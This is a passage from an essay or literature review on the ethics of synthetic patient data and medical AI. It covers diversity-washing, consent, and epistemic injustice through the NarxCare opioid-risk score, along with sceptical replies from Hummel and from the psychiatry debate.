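If synthetic patients work the same way, the result depends heavily on who else is in the records. If the hypothetical cleaner's hospital has correctly recorded heart attacks without chest pain in older men with diabetes, a generator might transfer that pattern to women like her. If the hospital has never recorded such a heart attack in anyone, the generator has nothing to transfer. Superficially similar cases would not be enough either. FourCastNet's reduced training data still contained storms from outside the tropics with equally low air pressure, but different physics drives those storms, and they did not help.

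This is only an analogy, since FourCastNet predicts weather and does not generate patients. The nearest medical evidence is Marchesi and colleagues' sepsis experiment, in which the generator largely compensated for the missing women, though its training data still included some women. Baggio's claim that generators cannot accurately represent underrepresented groups is therefore too broad. It is more plausible for clinical presentations that are missing from everyone's records.

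### Synthetic trust and diversity-washing

Koul and colleagues define synthetic trust as "unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data". It comes from assuming that the data preserves the clinical validity and demographic diversity of real populations. A researcher who sees 1,000 Native American records may conclude that the dataset covers the group well and stop looking for more patients. In another of their examples, a hospital has few emergency records for native Alaskans and adds synthetic ones, and the resulting model misjudges how much care the community needs.

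Both examples are hypothetical. Koul and colleagues attribute synthetic trust to familiar biases, such as the tendency to prefer an automated result to human judgement, but they report no experiment in which anyone trusted a model more because its data was synthetic. They suggest ways to check whether trust is deserved, such as requiring that sensitivity fall by no more than about 5 per cent in underrepresented groups. That would be hard to apply to their own example, because with ten patients a single missed diagnosis lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points. Their argument and proposed safeguards cover only structured records, not images or text, so they do not directly apply to AMIE's simulated dialogues or to synthetic X-rays.

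Facial recognition provides more concrete evidence. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) use the term diversity-washing for synthetic data that only superficially answers valid criticism of a dataset's diversity. One of their examples is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 artificial faces built from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and even fewer were of several other groups, including Black women. The software can vary hair, expression and clothing endlessly, but every Black man in the dataset derives from those 30 scans. Whitney and Norman call this "statistical diversity without representational diversity".

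They also describe a failure one of them ran into while building a dataset to evaluate facial recognition. A commercial face generator, asked to randomise race, returned mostly White men and women. The result looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women, but the software lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. Moroianu and colleagues had a similar shortfall in their synthetic X-rays of Asian patients, but they found it through their own checks.

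These cases show that a synthetic dataset can be much less diverse than it looks. Whitney and Norman did not measure whether a model trained on such faces performs worse, and having few real faces to draw on may matter more for recognising people than having few real patients does for detecting pneumonia. But a hospital that generates 1,000 patients from ten would be drawing on even fewer real people than Microsoft did.

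### Who should consent

Baggio argues that using synthetic patients still requires consent from two groups of real people. Those whose records train the generator should know that it will use their records to create artificial patients, perhaps from groups they hardly resemble. Patients should know when the advice they receive rests partly on synthetic data. She doubts that either group can give properly informed consent. Doctors and patients already share a "double ignorance" about how medical AI works, and synthetic data adds to it because neither can explain how the generator determines what a realistic patient looks like. Patients who face language barriers, have had less schooling or have good reason to mistrust doctors would be at the greatest disadvantage.

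Developers often do not need permission from the people whose records they use. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* reports that regulators in the United Kingdom and Singapore allow developers to train generators on personal records without separate consent, though in the UK they need another lawful basis. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, a paper on the European Health Data Space, says that many of these people may never have explicitly agreed to such a use. WashU Medicine lists a September 2025 *Nature* report headlined "AI-generated medical data can sidestep usual ethics review, universities say".

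None of this refutes Baggio, because a practice can be legal and still be wrong. But she needs to explain why training a generator requires more consent than other research on the same records. Her reason is that the records will be used to represent other people, but ordinary medical research does this too, whenever doctors apply trial results to patients unlike the participants.

Patients disagree about whether doctors need their consent to use AI in their care. In focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, one participant "could not care less" and expected doctors to use it without asking. Others thought one broad consent was enough, and some wanted to be asked every time. They were discussing AI that analyses their data, not the data used to train it. Most patients would probably care more about how often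 the software is wrong for people like them than about how a synthetic data generator works. A doctor can tell them the error rate without understanding neural networks, but only if somebody has tested the software on enough such people. For underserved patients, a lack of such testing seems a more serious threat to informed consent than opacity.

Baggio also considers the comparison with imputation. She quotes Randall and colleagues, who observe that imputing the race of someone who declined to state it in a survey "overrides that initial refusal". She replies that survey participants at least agreed to take part, whereas synthetic patients never existed and never consented. This is unconvincing, because imputation overrules a real person's choice and nobody can wrong a patient who does not exist. She adds, more convincingly, that faults in an old practice do not excuse similar faults in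 a new one.

Consent also gives regulators a way to act against harmful software. Whitney and Norman, one of whom has worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describe settlements that required companies to delete both the data they had collected deceptively and the models they had trained on it. One involved Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WeightWatchers. If a company instead trains its models on synthetic data made from the original data, investigators may struggle to prove which models derive from it. Regulators could still act against a product that treats people unfairly, as the FTC did over the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's biased facial recognition, but by then the product may already have done harm. This legal argument is about what could happen, and Whitney and Norman cite no case in which synthetic data blocked FTC enforcement.

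### Whether anyone still recruits real people

Supporters of synthetic data can reply that some groups are hard to reach, and that synthetic patients at least give them some presence in research. Baggio answers that nobody knows whether the synthetic patients resemble the people in those groups, and that a false impression of inclusion may be worse than an acknowledged gap because it draws money and attention away from removing the barriers.

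In *Synthetic Data and Health Equity*, a review for the Social Science Research Council, Gallon (2024) questions the phrase "hard to reach". She traces the idea to the Heckler Report, a 1985 US government study of minority health, which described minority communities as growing quickly, highly mobile and therefore difficult to track. She argues that the report unintentionally made the lack of data seem natural, as though the communities were the cause and not the way officials collected data. Her counterexample is All of Us, a US research programme set up in 2015 that tries to earn trust through transparency. By 2024 nearly half a million people had shared their health records and given a biological sample. This shows that patient recruitment can work on a large scale, although the total does not show how many participants came from underserved groups.

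Gallon also thinks collecting data does some good in itself. Surveys and focus groups take time, but they can let patients say which health problems matter to them and build some trust in the people asking. Developers who generate the data instead may "leapfrog" this work. Susser and colleagues expect the temptation to do this to be greatest where real data costs most to collect. In *Getting real about synthetic data ethics* (2024), Shanley, Hogenboom and colleagues add that enthusiasm for synthetic data could further reduce the credit researchers get for collecting and maintaining real datasets.

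All of this is plausible, but none of these writers identifies a hospital or company that recruited fewer people because it had synthetic patients. Gallon says the effect on health equity "remains to be seen". A study could compare recruitment before and after research groups adopt synthetic data. The effect may well vary, since a hospital could lose a great deal by generating patients if it had been about to pay for outreach, but less if it would never have recruited anyone.

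Whitney and Norman suggest that communities could create synthetic data about themselves. This would answer Baggio's complaint that developers invent members of underserved groups without consulting those groups. A community might also know about symptoms that its local hospital has never recorded, though somebody would still have to check these symptoms against real patients.

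## The view that patients are wronged as knowers

Critics of false inclusion worry mainly that synthetic patients are inaccurate. Some philosophers think medical AI can wrong a patient even when its output is correct, because of how the clinic treats what she knows. A patient who describes her pain is giving evidence. If the doctor reads a number off a screen and stops listening, the patient has no part in a decision she could have helped to make. Fricker calls this epistemic objectification, though she sees nothing wrong with getting information from a patient's body, as a blood test does, so long as what the patient says also counts.

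Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, applies the idea to software. One of her hypothetical patients refuses blood transfusions. The software recommends chemotherapy that would require one, and repeats the recommendation because it cannot take the patient's refusal into account. Pozzi stipulates that the doctor does not step in, so the example is simpler than real clinical practice. Her main example is a deployed system, the US opioid-risk score NarxCare. NarxCare scores patients from real prescription records rather than synthetic data, but much of the argument about medical AI and epistemic injustice relies on this example.

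### A score that outweighs the patient

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, known as prescription drug monitoring programs. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, analyses these records and shows doctors and pharmacists a patient's past prescriptions and risk scores. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of the 54 US programs have adopted it. A manual from Idaho's licensing division (Idaho DOPL, 2024) has separate sections on the Narx Scores and on an Overdose Risk Score.

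The algorithm is proprietary, but some of its inputs are public. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* describes an attempt to approximate the overdose score using features from the maker's documentation, including total opioid dose, number of prescribers and switching between pharmacies. Any of these may have an innocent explanation. Pozzi points out that seriously ill people see several specialists, and that people in rural areas travel a long way to a pharmacy, which she lists as another warning sign. Citing the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, she adds that the score draws on criminal history and past sexual abuse. This is harder to confirm, because Bamboo Health describes NarxCare as analysing data from the monitoring programs, and a prescription database would not normally contain either kind of information.

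Pozzi takes the case of Kathryn from a 2021 article in *Wired* by the journalist Maia Szalavitz. In July 2020 a hospital gave Kathryn opioids for severe abdominal pain caused by endometriosis, then sent her home a few days later while she was still unwell. A member of staff told her she probably didn't realise "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist dropped her and pharmacies turned her away. Kathryn had never misused drugs. She eventually worked out that the likely cause of the high scores was strong medicine for her sick pets, but she could not get her record corrected.

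Pozzi calls this testimonial injustice. When doctors cannot check a patient's story, as with much chronic pain, they look for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, signs that a speaker is reliable. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was such a marker. Pozzi argues that doctors now use the risk score as one, so a high score makes them less likely to believe the patient's own account. In Pozzi's view, a doctor with good reason to distrust a patient does her no injustice, but a population-level correlation applied to one person without looking at her circumstances is not a good reason.

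Kathryn's story shows that this can happen but not how often. Pozzi's wider evidence comes from interviews with doctors. Doctors interviewed by Leichtling and colleagues said they declined to prescribe to new patients with a worrying database profile unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Hildebran and colleagues quote one doctor who kept the database secret from patients as far as possible, and another who left the room to fetch the report and then confronted patients who seemed to be lying. This is good evidence that database checks can shut down a conversation. But these doctors were describing prescription reports, and a list of past prescriptions can make a doctor suspicious without any algorithm.

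Pozzi also says that the law requires doctors to observe the recommendations, but the rules she describes are less strict. They vary by state, and by the count she cites, thirteen states require clinicians to consult the records, which does not oblige them to obey a score. Doctors may still be under strong pressure, because those who prescribe to flagged patients risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. Bamboo Health (2022) tells clinicians to use NarxCare to support their decisions, "not displace them".

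### How often the score is wrong

An independent study run through the clinical trials network of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse tested NarxCare's narcotic score as a measure of opioid misuse. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* quotes the study's conclusion that the tool is an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". A screener identifies people who need a closer look, and it will always flag some who have no problem. The finding therefore supports treating a high score as a reason to start a conversation with a patient like Kathryn, but not as a reason to send her home.

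Overdose is also hard to predict because it is rare. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 hypothetical patients will overdose, and that a score flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 240 patients who overdose and 4,985 who do not, so about 95 per cent of its warnings will be false alarms. Any score for a rare event has this problem unless its false positive rate is very low.

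A rival tool from the records company Epic shows how a reassuring figure can mislead. *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* covered 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that the tool was right about 99.7 per cent of the patients it rated low risk. Yet it had flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, a sensitivity of about 8 per cent. Only about one patient in 300 had either outcome, so rating everybody low risk would also have been right 99.7 per cent of the time. These results do not carry over to NarxCare, which uses a different model.

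Even an accurate score could do harm if clinics respond to it badly. The pain specialist Lynn Webster told Pain News Network that overestimated NarxCare scores may lead doctors to forcibly cut patients' doses or abandon them, which could raise their risk of overdose. Della Croce has similarly linked epistemic injustice with breaches of non-maleficence because it causes harm. But *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* reports no evidence that NarxCare is safe or reduces overdose deaths, and no assessment of whether it widens gaps in access to care. The same review estimates that NarxCare could reach over a billion clinical encounters a year. The case for epistemic injustice therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, interviews and at least one well-described patient, without a reliable count of people wrongly flagged.

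Two critics accept much of this but doubt that the software adds a new kind of wrong. Gillett objects that doctors disbelieved patients long before scores existed. Pozzi agrees, but replies that a patient can at least hope to find a less prejudiced doctor, whereas her score goes with her from clinic to clinic. Nguyen thinks the real problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and that training could reduce it. Pozzi answers that a sceptical doctor would still find it hard to go against the score, because of the legal risk and because nobody can see how the system reached it. Both replies imply that the clinic's rules matter at least as much as the algorithm.

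### Who decides what the words mean

Pozzi's second charge against NarxCare is automated hermeneutical appropriation, her term for software taking over the interpretation that doctor and patient should do together. NarxCare's developers choose what to measure and where to set the threshold for concern. In practice, she argues, a red flag comes to mean "addict" whether or not the patient meets the medical definition of addiction. She counts this as hermeneutical injustice only if the system has unwarranted influence over meanings, this influence makes it harder for patients and doctors to understand each other, and the resulting disadvantage falls particularly on people who are already marginalised.

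The charge fits Kathryn less well than the first one. She knew what addiction was and that she did not have it, and she worked out why the score was high, but she had no way to make anyone act on this. Pozzi allows for cases where a concept exists but misrepresents the person it is applied to, as official definitions of homosexuality did in the 1950s. A young man who half believed such a definition might misunderstand himself. The same could happen to a patient in pain who begins to wonder, after enough refusals, whether she is an addict. Kathryn, however, never seems to have doubted herself.

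Hardalupas (2024), in *Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare*, starts from patients who do understand their own condition. People whose Covid symptoms lasted for months met doctors whose framework did not account for such an illness. These patients catalogued their experiences, wrote a report and established the term "Long COVID". Doctors who dismissed this work as anecdote committed contributory injustice, because they refused to use a concept that was available to them.

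According to Hardalupas, AI makes such injustice harder to correct through "epistemic calcification", in which a way of understanding illness becomes harder to change once an institution builds it into software. Developers decide which labels a system will learn, and clinics then collect data in the form it needs. If a tool diagnoses skin conditions from photographs alone, how the skin feels to the patient stops counting as evidence. Adding more kinds of patient to the training data, whether real or synthetic, may reduce bias but does not change the labels. A developer could generate a balanced set of photographs covering every skin colour without asking any patient about symptoms such as itching.

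Hardalupas gives two medical examples. The much weaker one is a widely used US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This was clearly unjust, but the problem looks like a badly chosen measure. Replacing it with one that combined health with cost removed 84 per cent of the bias, so the framework had not hardened very much. Hardalupas replies that some bias remained and that patients still had no say in defining their needs.

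In the better example, the developers of diagnostic tools for autism relied on research that presents autistic people as lacking insight into themselves and others. Autistic people have their own accounts of autism, but the developers gave more weight to carers and clinicians. Contributory injustice requires the neglect of an existing body of understanding, and the developers neglected these accounts.

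### Generative models and the question of control

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describe four kinds of injustice involving models that produce text and images. First, a model can repeat prejudices from its training data on a large scale. Second, people can deliberately use a model to discredit others. Third, a model can misrepresent lives that it has no means of understanding, which they call generative hermeneutical ignorance. Fourth, a model can give some groups worse access to information, for instance by working less well in their language. They argue that the first kind depends on a credibility excess, meaning that people trust the machine more than they should and so believe it over the people it describes.

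Kay and colleagues take their examples from outside medicine. In one, the image generator Midjourney produced group photographs set in different historical periods, in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors all smile at the camera like modern Americans. The pictures are attractive and detailed, and a viewer could easily miss the error. A language model asked to play patients might similarly make them all describe their symptoms in order, like well-educated English speakers. This is an inference from the Midjourney example, and Kay and colleagues did not test it.

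Other writers place the injustice in the wider system of care. Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, treat decision-support software as a means by which patients, clinicians and researchers share knowledge. Medical practice loses the knowledge that the software cannot convey, such as how a patient lives with her disease or what she counts as good health. They therefore resist the idea that doctors will soon have a duty to use AI because it is the state of the art. If they are right, a patient could be excluded even though no single doctor intended it, and a kinder doctor could not fully repair the harm.

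Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* that giving a human the final say, as hospitals often reassure patients they do, is not enough for meaningful control. On their account, the whole system, people and software together, must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved (the tracking condition), and at least one person must understand what the software can do and accept responsibility for it (the tracing condition). The relevant reasons include patients' reasons. If the clinic discounts what a patient says, her reasons never reach the system, and it fails the tracking condition even with a doctor in charge. The doctor who sent the hypothetical cleaner home could have overruled the triage software, but he had no reason to do so if he paid no attention to her aching jaw.

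### From the patient's words to the synthetic record

These accounts mostly concern software trained on real data. Extending them to synthetic data takes five steps, some better supported than others.

| What happens | Possible injustice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor leaves out or rewrites what the patient said | Testimonial or contributory | Studies of ordinary care; Hardalupas's argument |
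| The generator learns from the resulting record | None by itself, though it can spread an earlier one | Laboratory experiments on numbers and images; inference for patients' words |
| Synthetic patients stand in for people nobody asked | Participatory or contributory | Argument |
| A doctor weighs the model's output against the patient's account | Testimonial | Interviews and one case on opioid prescribing; inference for synthetic data |
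| The patient cannot object | Hermeneutical, if she lacks the concepts | Pozzi's argument from NarxCare; inference for synthetic data |

Medical records contain what clinicians chose to write down. Pozzi cites research showing that people often underestimate women's pain, and that false beliefs about how much pain Black patients can bear lead to undertreatment. The same biases could easily lead doctors to understate pain in the record, although the research she cites concerns how people judge and treat pain, not what doctors write. A doctor who understates a patient's pain out of prejudice commits testimonial injustice. If he knows the patient's own term for what she feels but ignores it, the injustice is contributory. Sometimes the form has no place to record what she feels. Pozzi thinks that a standard protocol can become unjust in this way if staff use it to decide what counts as knowledge,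 but not if they also take the time to listen.

A generator then reproduces the patterns in these records, including the doctors' omissions. Experiments by Marchesi and colleagues and by Callender and colleagues showed that generators can also distort measurements and the make-up of a group, but they did not examine whether patients' own descriptions survive. Copying a dismissive note removes a chance to correct it, although the copying is not a new act of dismissal. A researcher who doubts a real note can sometimes ask the patient what she meant or compare it with what the nurse wrote that night, but a synthetic record has no patient to ask.

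The argument is most distinctive where synthetic patients replace people whom nobody consulted. *Can LLM-generated synthetic data be representative?*, a position paper that is not about medicine, distinguishes representation in data from representation by data. Adding more surnames to a dataset so that software recognises them is representation in data. Having a language model answer a survey as a member of some group is representation by data, because the model speaks for the group. By this test, balancing chest X-rays across racial groups is fairly innocent because it uses nobody's testimony, but a simulated consultation is more troubling. If a developer asks a model to play a night cleaner with diabetes who speaks English as a second language, the model has to make up her words from what it has learned about such people, and the paper warns that this invites the stereotyping that Fricker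 describes.

The paper also argues that developers would have to collect real voices to know whether the synthetic ones are accurate, and could then simply use the real ones. That conclusion does not follow, because a few hundred real accounts might be enough to check a simulation but far too few to train a chatbot. The argument does show that developers still have to ask some people.

The kind of injustice here is less obvious. Nobody disbelieved the cleaner, because nobody spoke to her. Fricker's account of testimonial injustice includes cases where prejudice keeps people from being asked at all, but a developer may have skipped the interviews just to save money. A better fit is participatory injustice, a term Pozzi takes from the philosopher Christopher Hookway for unfair exclusion from the wider work of inquiry, such as raising questions and suggesting explanations. Her example is Karim,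 a mental health chatbot that a Silicon Valley company launched for Syrian refugees in Lebanon in 2016. The company reportedly piloted it on 60 people, "mostly men and boys", in a country with more than a million Syrian refugees, and the chatbot had trouble with the variety of Arabic dialects. Karim is not a synthetic-data case either, but a developer who trains a chatbot on imagined refugees could leave out real ones entirely.

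The comparison with NarxCare becomes weaker once the finished model is used in the clinic. An opioid score bears directly on whether the doctor should trust the patient, whereas the cleaner's triage score concerns her heart. A doctor who believes what she tells him but trusts the software has made only a medical mistake. He commits testimonial injustice if he concludes from the low risk score that she must be exaggerating, and is readier to think so because of who she is. This could happen with any diagnostic software. Whether it has happened with software trained on synthetic data is unknown, partly because companies rarely disclose their training data.

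Lastly, the patient may be unable to object. Pozzi notes that some patients who were denied opioids did not know that a score was involved. They lacked information rather than concepts. Cardiologists already know that a heart attack can present as nausea and jaw pain, so if the cleaner does not know it, the problem is that nobody told her. Hermeneutical injustice is a greater danger where medicine has no concept yet. Suppose that in the spring of 2020 researchers had studied Covid using synthetic patients generated from the first hospital records. Few or none of these patients would have had symptoms months later, and none could have joined an online group to compare experiences. Long Covid might have taken longer to be named. This is speculation, but it illustrates how real patients, unlike synthetic ones, can help medicine recognize a condition it has no concept for.

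Most of these wrongs can also occur when a model trains only on real records, since doctors already write dismissive notes, defer to software and leave patients uninformed. With synthetic data, there is also no real person behind the record, and developers may be tempted not to ask anyone. The argument is therefore strongest against developers who simulate patients' speech instead of talking to patients, and weak against those who use synthetic scans to supplement real ones.

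Generative models could even help patients be heard. Kay and colleagues suggest using them to put into words experiences people struggle to express. In *Dimensions of Algorithmic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, Pozzi (2025) thinks this might help patients describe their symptoms, provided doctors do not come to trust the model's version over the patient's.

### Whether a generator can commit an injustice

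Testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, and a generator has no beliefs about anyone's honesty. Pozzi herself says that attributing prejudice to a machine learning system would be "a category mistake". A chatbot that takes a medical history is closer to being a hearer, since it asks questions and its diagnosis depends on the answers. It may serve patients with poor English badly, as AMIE did in simulation, but misunderstanding a patient is not the same as disbelieving her. Speech recognition failed similarly when it forced African American users to change how they spoke, and Kay and colleagues class that failure as a problem of access.

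The prejudice that testimonial injustice requires could still come from people or institutions. A doctor can be prejudiced, and so can a developer who assumes that poor patients would have nothing useful to say. Institutions are harder to fit into the definition. Pozzi quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for whom testimonial exclusion becomes structural when institutions exclude people "without anyone having to decide to do so". An example would be a hospital that requires staff to follow the triage score whatever the patient says. The concept of hermeneutical injustice is easier to apply because Fricker never required a culprit for it.

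If the definition drops prejudice, it may cover every case in which a clinic trusts a machine too much. If the doctor would also have sent home a male executive with the same score and symptoms, he was careless, but it is not clear that he wronged the cleaner as a knower. In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) demands evidence of prejudice or a comparable exclusion before anyone makes that charge. Defenders of the structural account can meet this demand only by showing that the rules silence some patients more than others. For example, the cleaner may have to accept the score, whereas an executive who knows a cardiologist can get a second opinion that afternoon.

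If the injustice lies with people and institutions, better generators will not remove it, because a perfectly faithful generator would also reproduce a doctor's dismissive notes.

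## The view that accuracy matters most and epistemic injustice must be shown

Sceptics can grant that the hypothetical cleaner had bad care and still ask whether anyone wronged her as a knower. Hummel thinks writers on medical AI too often assume the answer is yes. He argues that a critic who accuses a system of epistemic injustice needs evidence both that the injustice is present and that it makes the system undesirable overall, since other moral considerations might outweigh it. His argument is philosophical and does not mention synthetic data, but anyone who makes the charge against synthetic data needs the same evidence.

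The first demand arises because Fricker defines testimonial injustice partly by its cause. A critic therefore has to show both that a doctor discounted a patient and why. Evidence about causes is scarce. Nielsen and colleagues found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is, in psychiatry or in the rest of medicine. The philosophers who first called it common in healthcare admitted that they had no such data, but later papers cite them as though they had.

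### Good and bad reasons for discounting a patient

Automation bias is a better-documented reason for doctors to trust a software score over what a patient tells them, but Hummel notes that it is not in itself an epistemic injustice. Fricker defines prejudice as an attitude towards a kind of person that resists contrary evidence because the person holding it is emotionally invested in it. A doctor who trusts the software over everyone has no such attitude and needs to learn how often the software is wrong. A prejudiced doctor may already know this, but overrule the software only for patients he respects.

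Sometimes a doctor is right to discount what a patient says. In *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010), David Coady describes a tension between two wrongs. A society may unfairly deprive a group of knowledge, for instance through bad schools, and hearers may unfairly disbelieve its members. The worse the first wrong, the weaker the complaint about the second, because people kept ignorant will more often be mistaken. In a passage that Hummel quotes, Coady says it is then "surely just as well if they are not given much credibility".

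Coady's preferred solution is to separate the claims about which a person is unjustly ignorant from those on which others unjustly disbelieve her. This distinction works well for the cleaner. She may not know that a heart attack can feel like this, so the clinic doesn't wrong her by giving little weight to her guess that she ate something bad. But she knows better than anyone that her jaw aches, and a doctor who lets a risk score override that report ignores what she does know.

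Hummel relies most on a condition from Byskov (2020), *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an “Injustice”?* To suffer discrimination as a knower, a person must have knowledge relevant to the decision. Airline passengers care a great deal about landing safely, but the pilot does not wrong them by ignoring their advice on how to fly. Hummel treats this condition as necessary, but Byskov's account is looser. He lists four other conditions: the person ends up at a disadvantage, the hearer is prejudiced, the decision affects the person, and the person already suffers other social injustices. He says that at least two of the five must hold, and that the injustice is greater when more of them do.

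Byskov even describes an injustice to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. If prejudice has kept Black people's accounts of discrimination out of public knowledge, a Black person with no such experience of her own is still worse off, because she cannot recognise the institutional bias that holds her back. A patient could likewise suffer because doctors dismissed earlier patients with her disease, even if she has nothing to add. So showing that she lacks relevant knowledge would not clear the clinic of injustice, though it might on Hummel's reading.

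Hummel also suggests that a doctor who gives a patient the credibility that the evidence supports is probably not treating her unjustly. Jennifer Lackey's *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) rejects this norm, arguing that it cannot rule out two kinds of testimonial injustice. The norm could fail in the hypothetical hospital if the files wrongly show that women like the cleaner nearly always have reflux. A doctor who follows the files would then be respecting his evidence but still believing her less than he should.

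### Framing a medical problem and then solving it

Hummel proposes dividing the use of medical AI into two stages. In the first, people construct a medical problem by deciding what counts as the disease, where the threshold for concern lies and which outcome to aim for. Software can shift these decisions without anyone intending it. For example, an opioid database that happens to reduce prescriptions may lead clinics to make reducing prescriptions their goal. Patients can suffer epistemic injustice at this stage if nobody considers their views, but Hummel does not think the definition of every medical problem has to reflect patients' lived experience. He asks whether people can still contest and revise the definition, or whether the software has made it hard to change, as Hardalupas fears.

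Once the problem is set, Hummel wants clinics to judge the software by whether it helps to solve it. That means comparing its accuracy with that of the judgement it would replace, and checking whether care actually improves. Suppose that, in a fair test, triage software catches 85 of 100 heart attacks and doctors who rely on what patients tell them catch 70, with the same number of false alarms. Rejecting the software out of respect for patients' testimony would mean missing 15 more heart attacks. According to Hummel, a clinic that follows the software in such a case can be described as committing no epistemic injustice, because the patients and doctors lack relevant knowledge on this narrow question, or as committing one that the benefits might outweigh.

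The overall figure could still mislead. If women like the cleaner had 20 of those 100 heart attacks, the software might miss 12 of theirs and only 3 of everyone else's, while the doctors missed 6 of the women's. The doctors would then be more accurate for these women, so the comparison has to be made group by group. Hummel agrees that unequally distributed errors strengthen the charge.

Hummel judges NarxCare in roughly this way. Patients whom one of its scores wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability and severe pain, and doctors are under heavy pressure to use NarxCare, so he concludes that it involves epistemic injustice. But he gives no evidence that prejudice caused anyone to discount these patients. His conclusion fits Byskov's conditions better than Fricker's definition, and it suggests that in practice he accepts a lower standard of proof than the one he sets out at the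 start.

Structural accounts require something close to this lower standard. Anderson's institutional injustice and Dotson's patterns of exclusion can occur without a prejudiced individual. Samaržija and Cerovac (2021), in *The Institutional Preconditions of Epistemic Justice*, argue that appeals to individual virtue overlook the social inequalities behind unjust exchanges, so institutions are responsible for the remedy. Hummel replies that such accounts also need evidence, though a critic can probably find out how a clinic's rules work more easily than what a doctor was thinking.

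### The dispute in psychiatry

Psychiatrists and philosophers have been arguing about this for longer. In *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017) claimed that people with mental disorders are even more vulnerable to epistemic injustice than people with physical illnesses. In one of their cases, a man on a psychiatric ward said he was related to the Soviet leader. Staff took this for a delusion, but it was true.

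Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *What does epistemic injustice add?*, defend an earlier editorial in which they called most such charges unfounded. They see cases like this one as innocent mistakes or poor care. They agree that real epistemic injustice is wrong, but think that the wrong "already has a perfectly adequate label: bad clinical reasoning". They add that doctors learned to involve patients in decisions without the concept. PubMed lists 127 publications from 2006, the year before Fricker's book, using the phrase "shared decision-making", and none of them appears to mention epistemic injustice. They also fear that the concept could do harm by teaching patients to see a doctor's doubt as a betrayal. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist ought to doubt a suicidal patient who denies a recent attempt, because the physical evidence points to one.

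Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, replies that no prominent theorist asks doctors to believe everything they hear. Credence should match the evidence, and the injustice lies in applying a different standard to a marginalised group. If a doctor puts a psychiatric patient's serious physical complaint down to anxiety without investigating, Aftab calls this both bad medicine and epistemic injustice, much as racist care is both bad and racist.

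His stronger reply, in *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?*, is that standards of good practice are fallible and patients' testimony is one way to find the gaps in them. Many doctors dismissed patients' reports of severe and lasting withdrawal from antidepressants, which delayed official recognition of the problem. These doctors may have been following the standards of the day, so it is hard to see how those standards could have exposed the mistake.

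In *Agential Epistemic Injustice in Clinical Interactions Is Bad for Medicine*, Bortolotti (2025) draws on recordings of real psychiatric assessments in British emergency services. A young man she calls Robert said he felt miserable and suicidal. The practitioner objected that he sometimes smiled and had plans for that evening, and sent him away with a self-help website and advice to continue his university counselling. He later returned twice, once after an overdose. Bortolotti argues that a practitioner who challenges a patient's account before exploring it loses the patient's trust and information needed to choose a treatment. She does not claim that a better conversation would have prevented the later visits or the overdose.

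This is a good answer to the worry that epistemic justice would get in the way of medicine, but it does not meet Hummel's first demand. Bortolotti says that two cases cannot show how common the problem is, and that the practitioner may have been trying to cope with scarce services. The recordings show that a patient's account was discounted, but not why.

She also holds that doctors should need stronger grounds to challenge what people say about their own feelings than to challenge other claims, because people have the most authority about their own feelings. Similarly, Pantazakos and Arnaud (2024), in *The Scope of Epistemic Injustice in Psychiatry*, want to limit the concept of testimonial injustice in their field to phenomenology, or what an experience is like for the person having it. Even this narrow version would protect the cleaner's report of an aching jaw.

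Kious and colleagues' scepticism about epistemic injustice gives little support to anyone who doubts the office cleaner's report. They defend psychiatrists partly by arguing that a psychiatric diagnosis often bears on a patient's reliability, whereas race does not. Cleaning offices for a living doesn't bear on it either. Their claim that the concept of epistemic injustice is redundant applies more easily to her case, since a critic could say instead that the triage software is inaccurate for women like her. But that criticism depends on being able to measure the inaccuracy.

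### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

Measuring accuracy requires knowing who had the disease, and developers often take this from medical records. If doctors misdiagnosed a group in the past, the test will count their mistakes as correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women like the cleaner came to a hospital with heart attacks, and doctors recorded 60 as heart attacks and 40 as reflux. One program reproduces the doctors' diagnoses and flags only the 60. Another also flags 30 of the 40 they missed. Neither flags anyone else.

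| | Program that imitates the doctors | Program that finds 30 more |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms according to the records | 0 | 30 |

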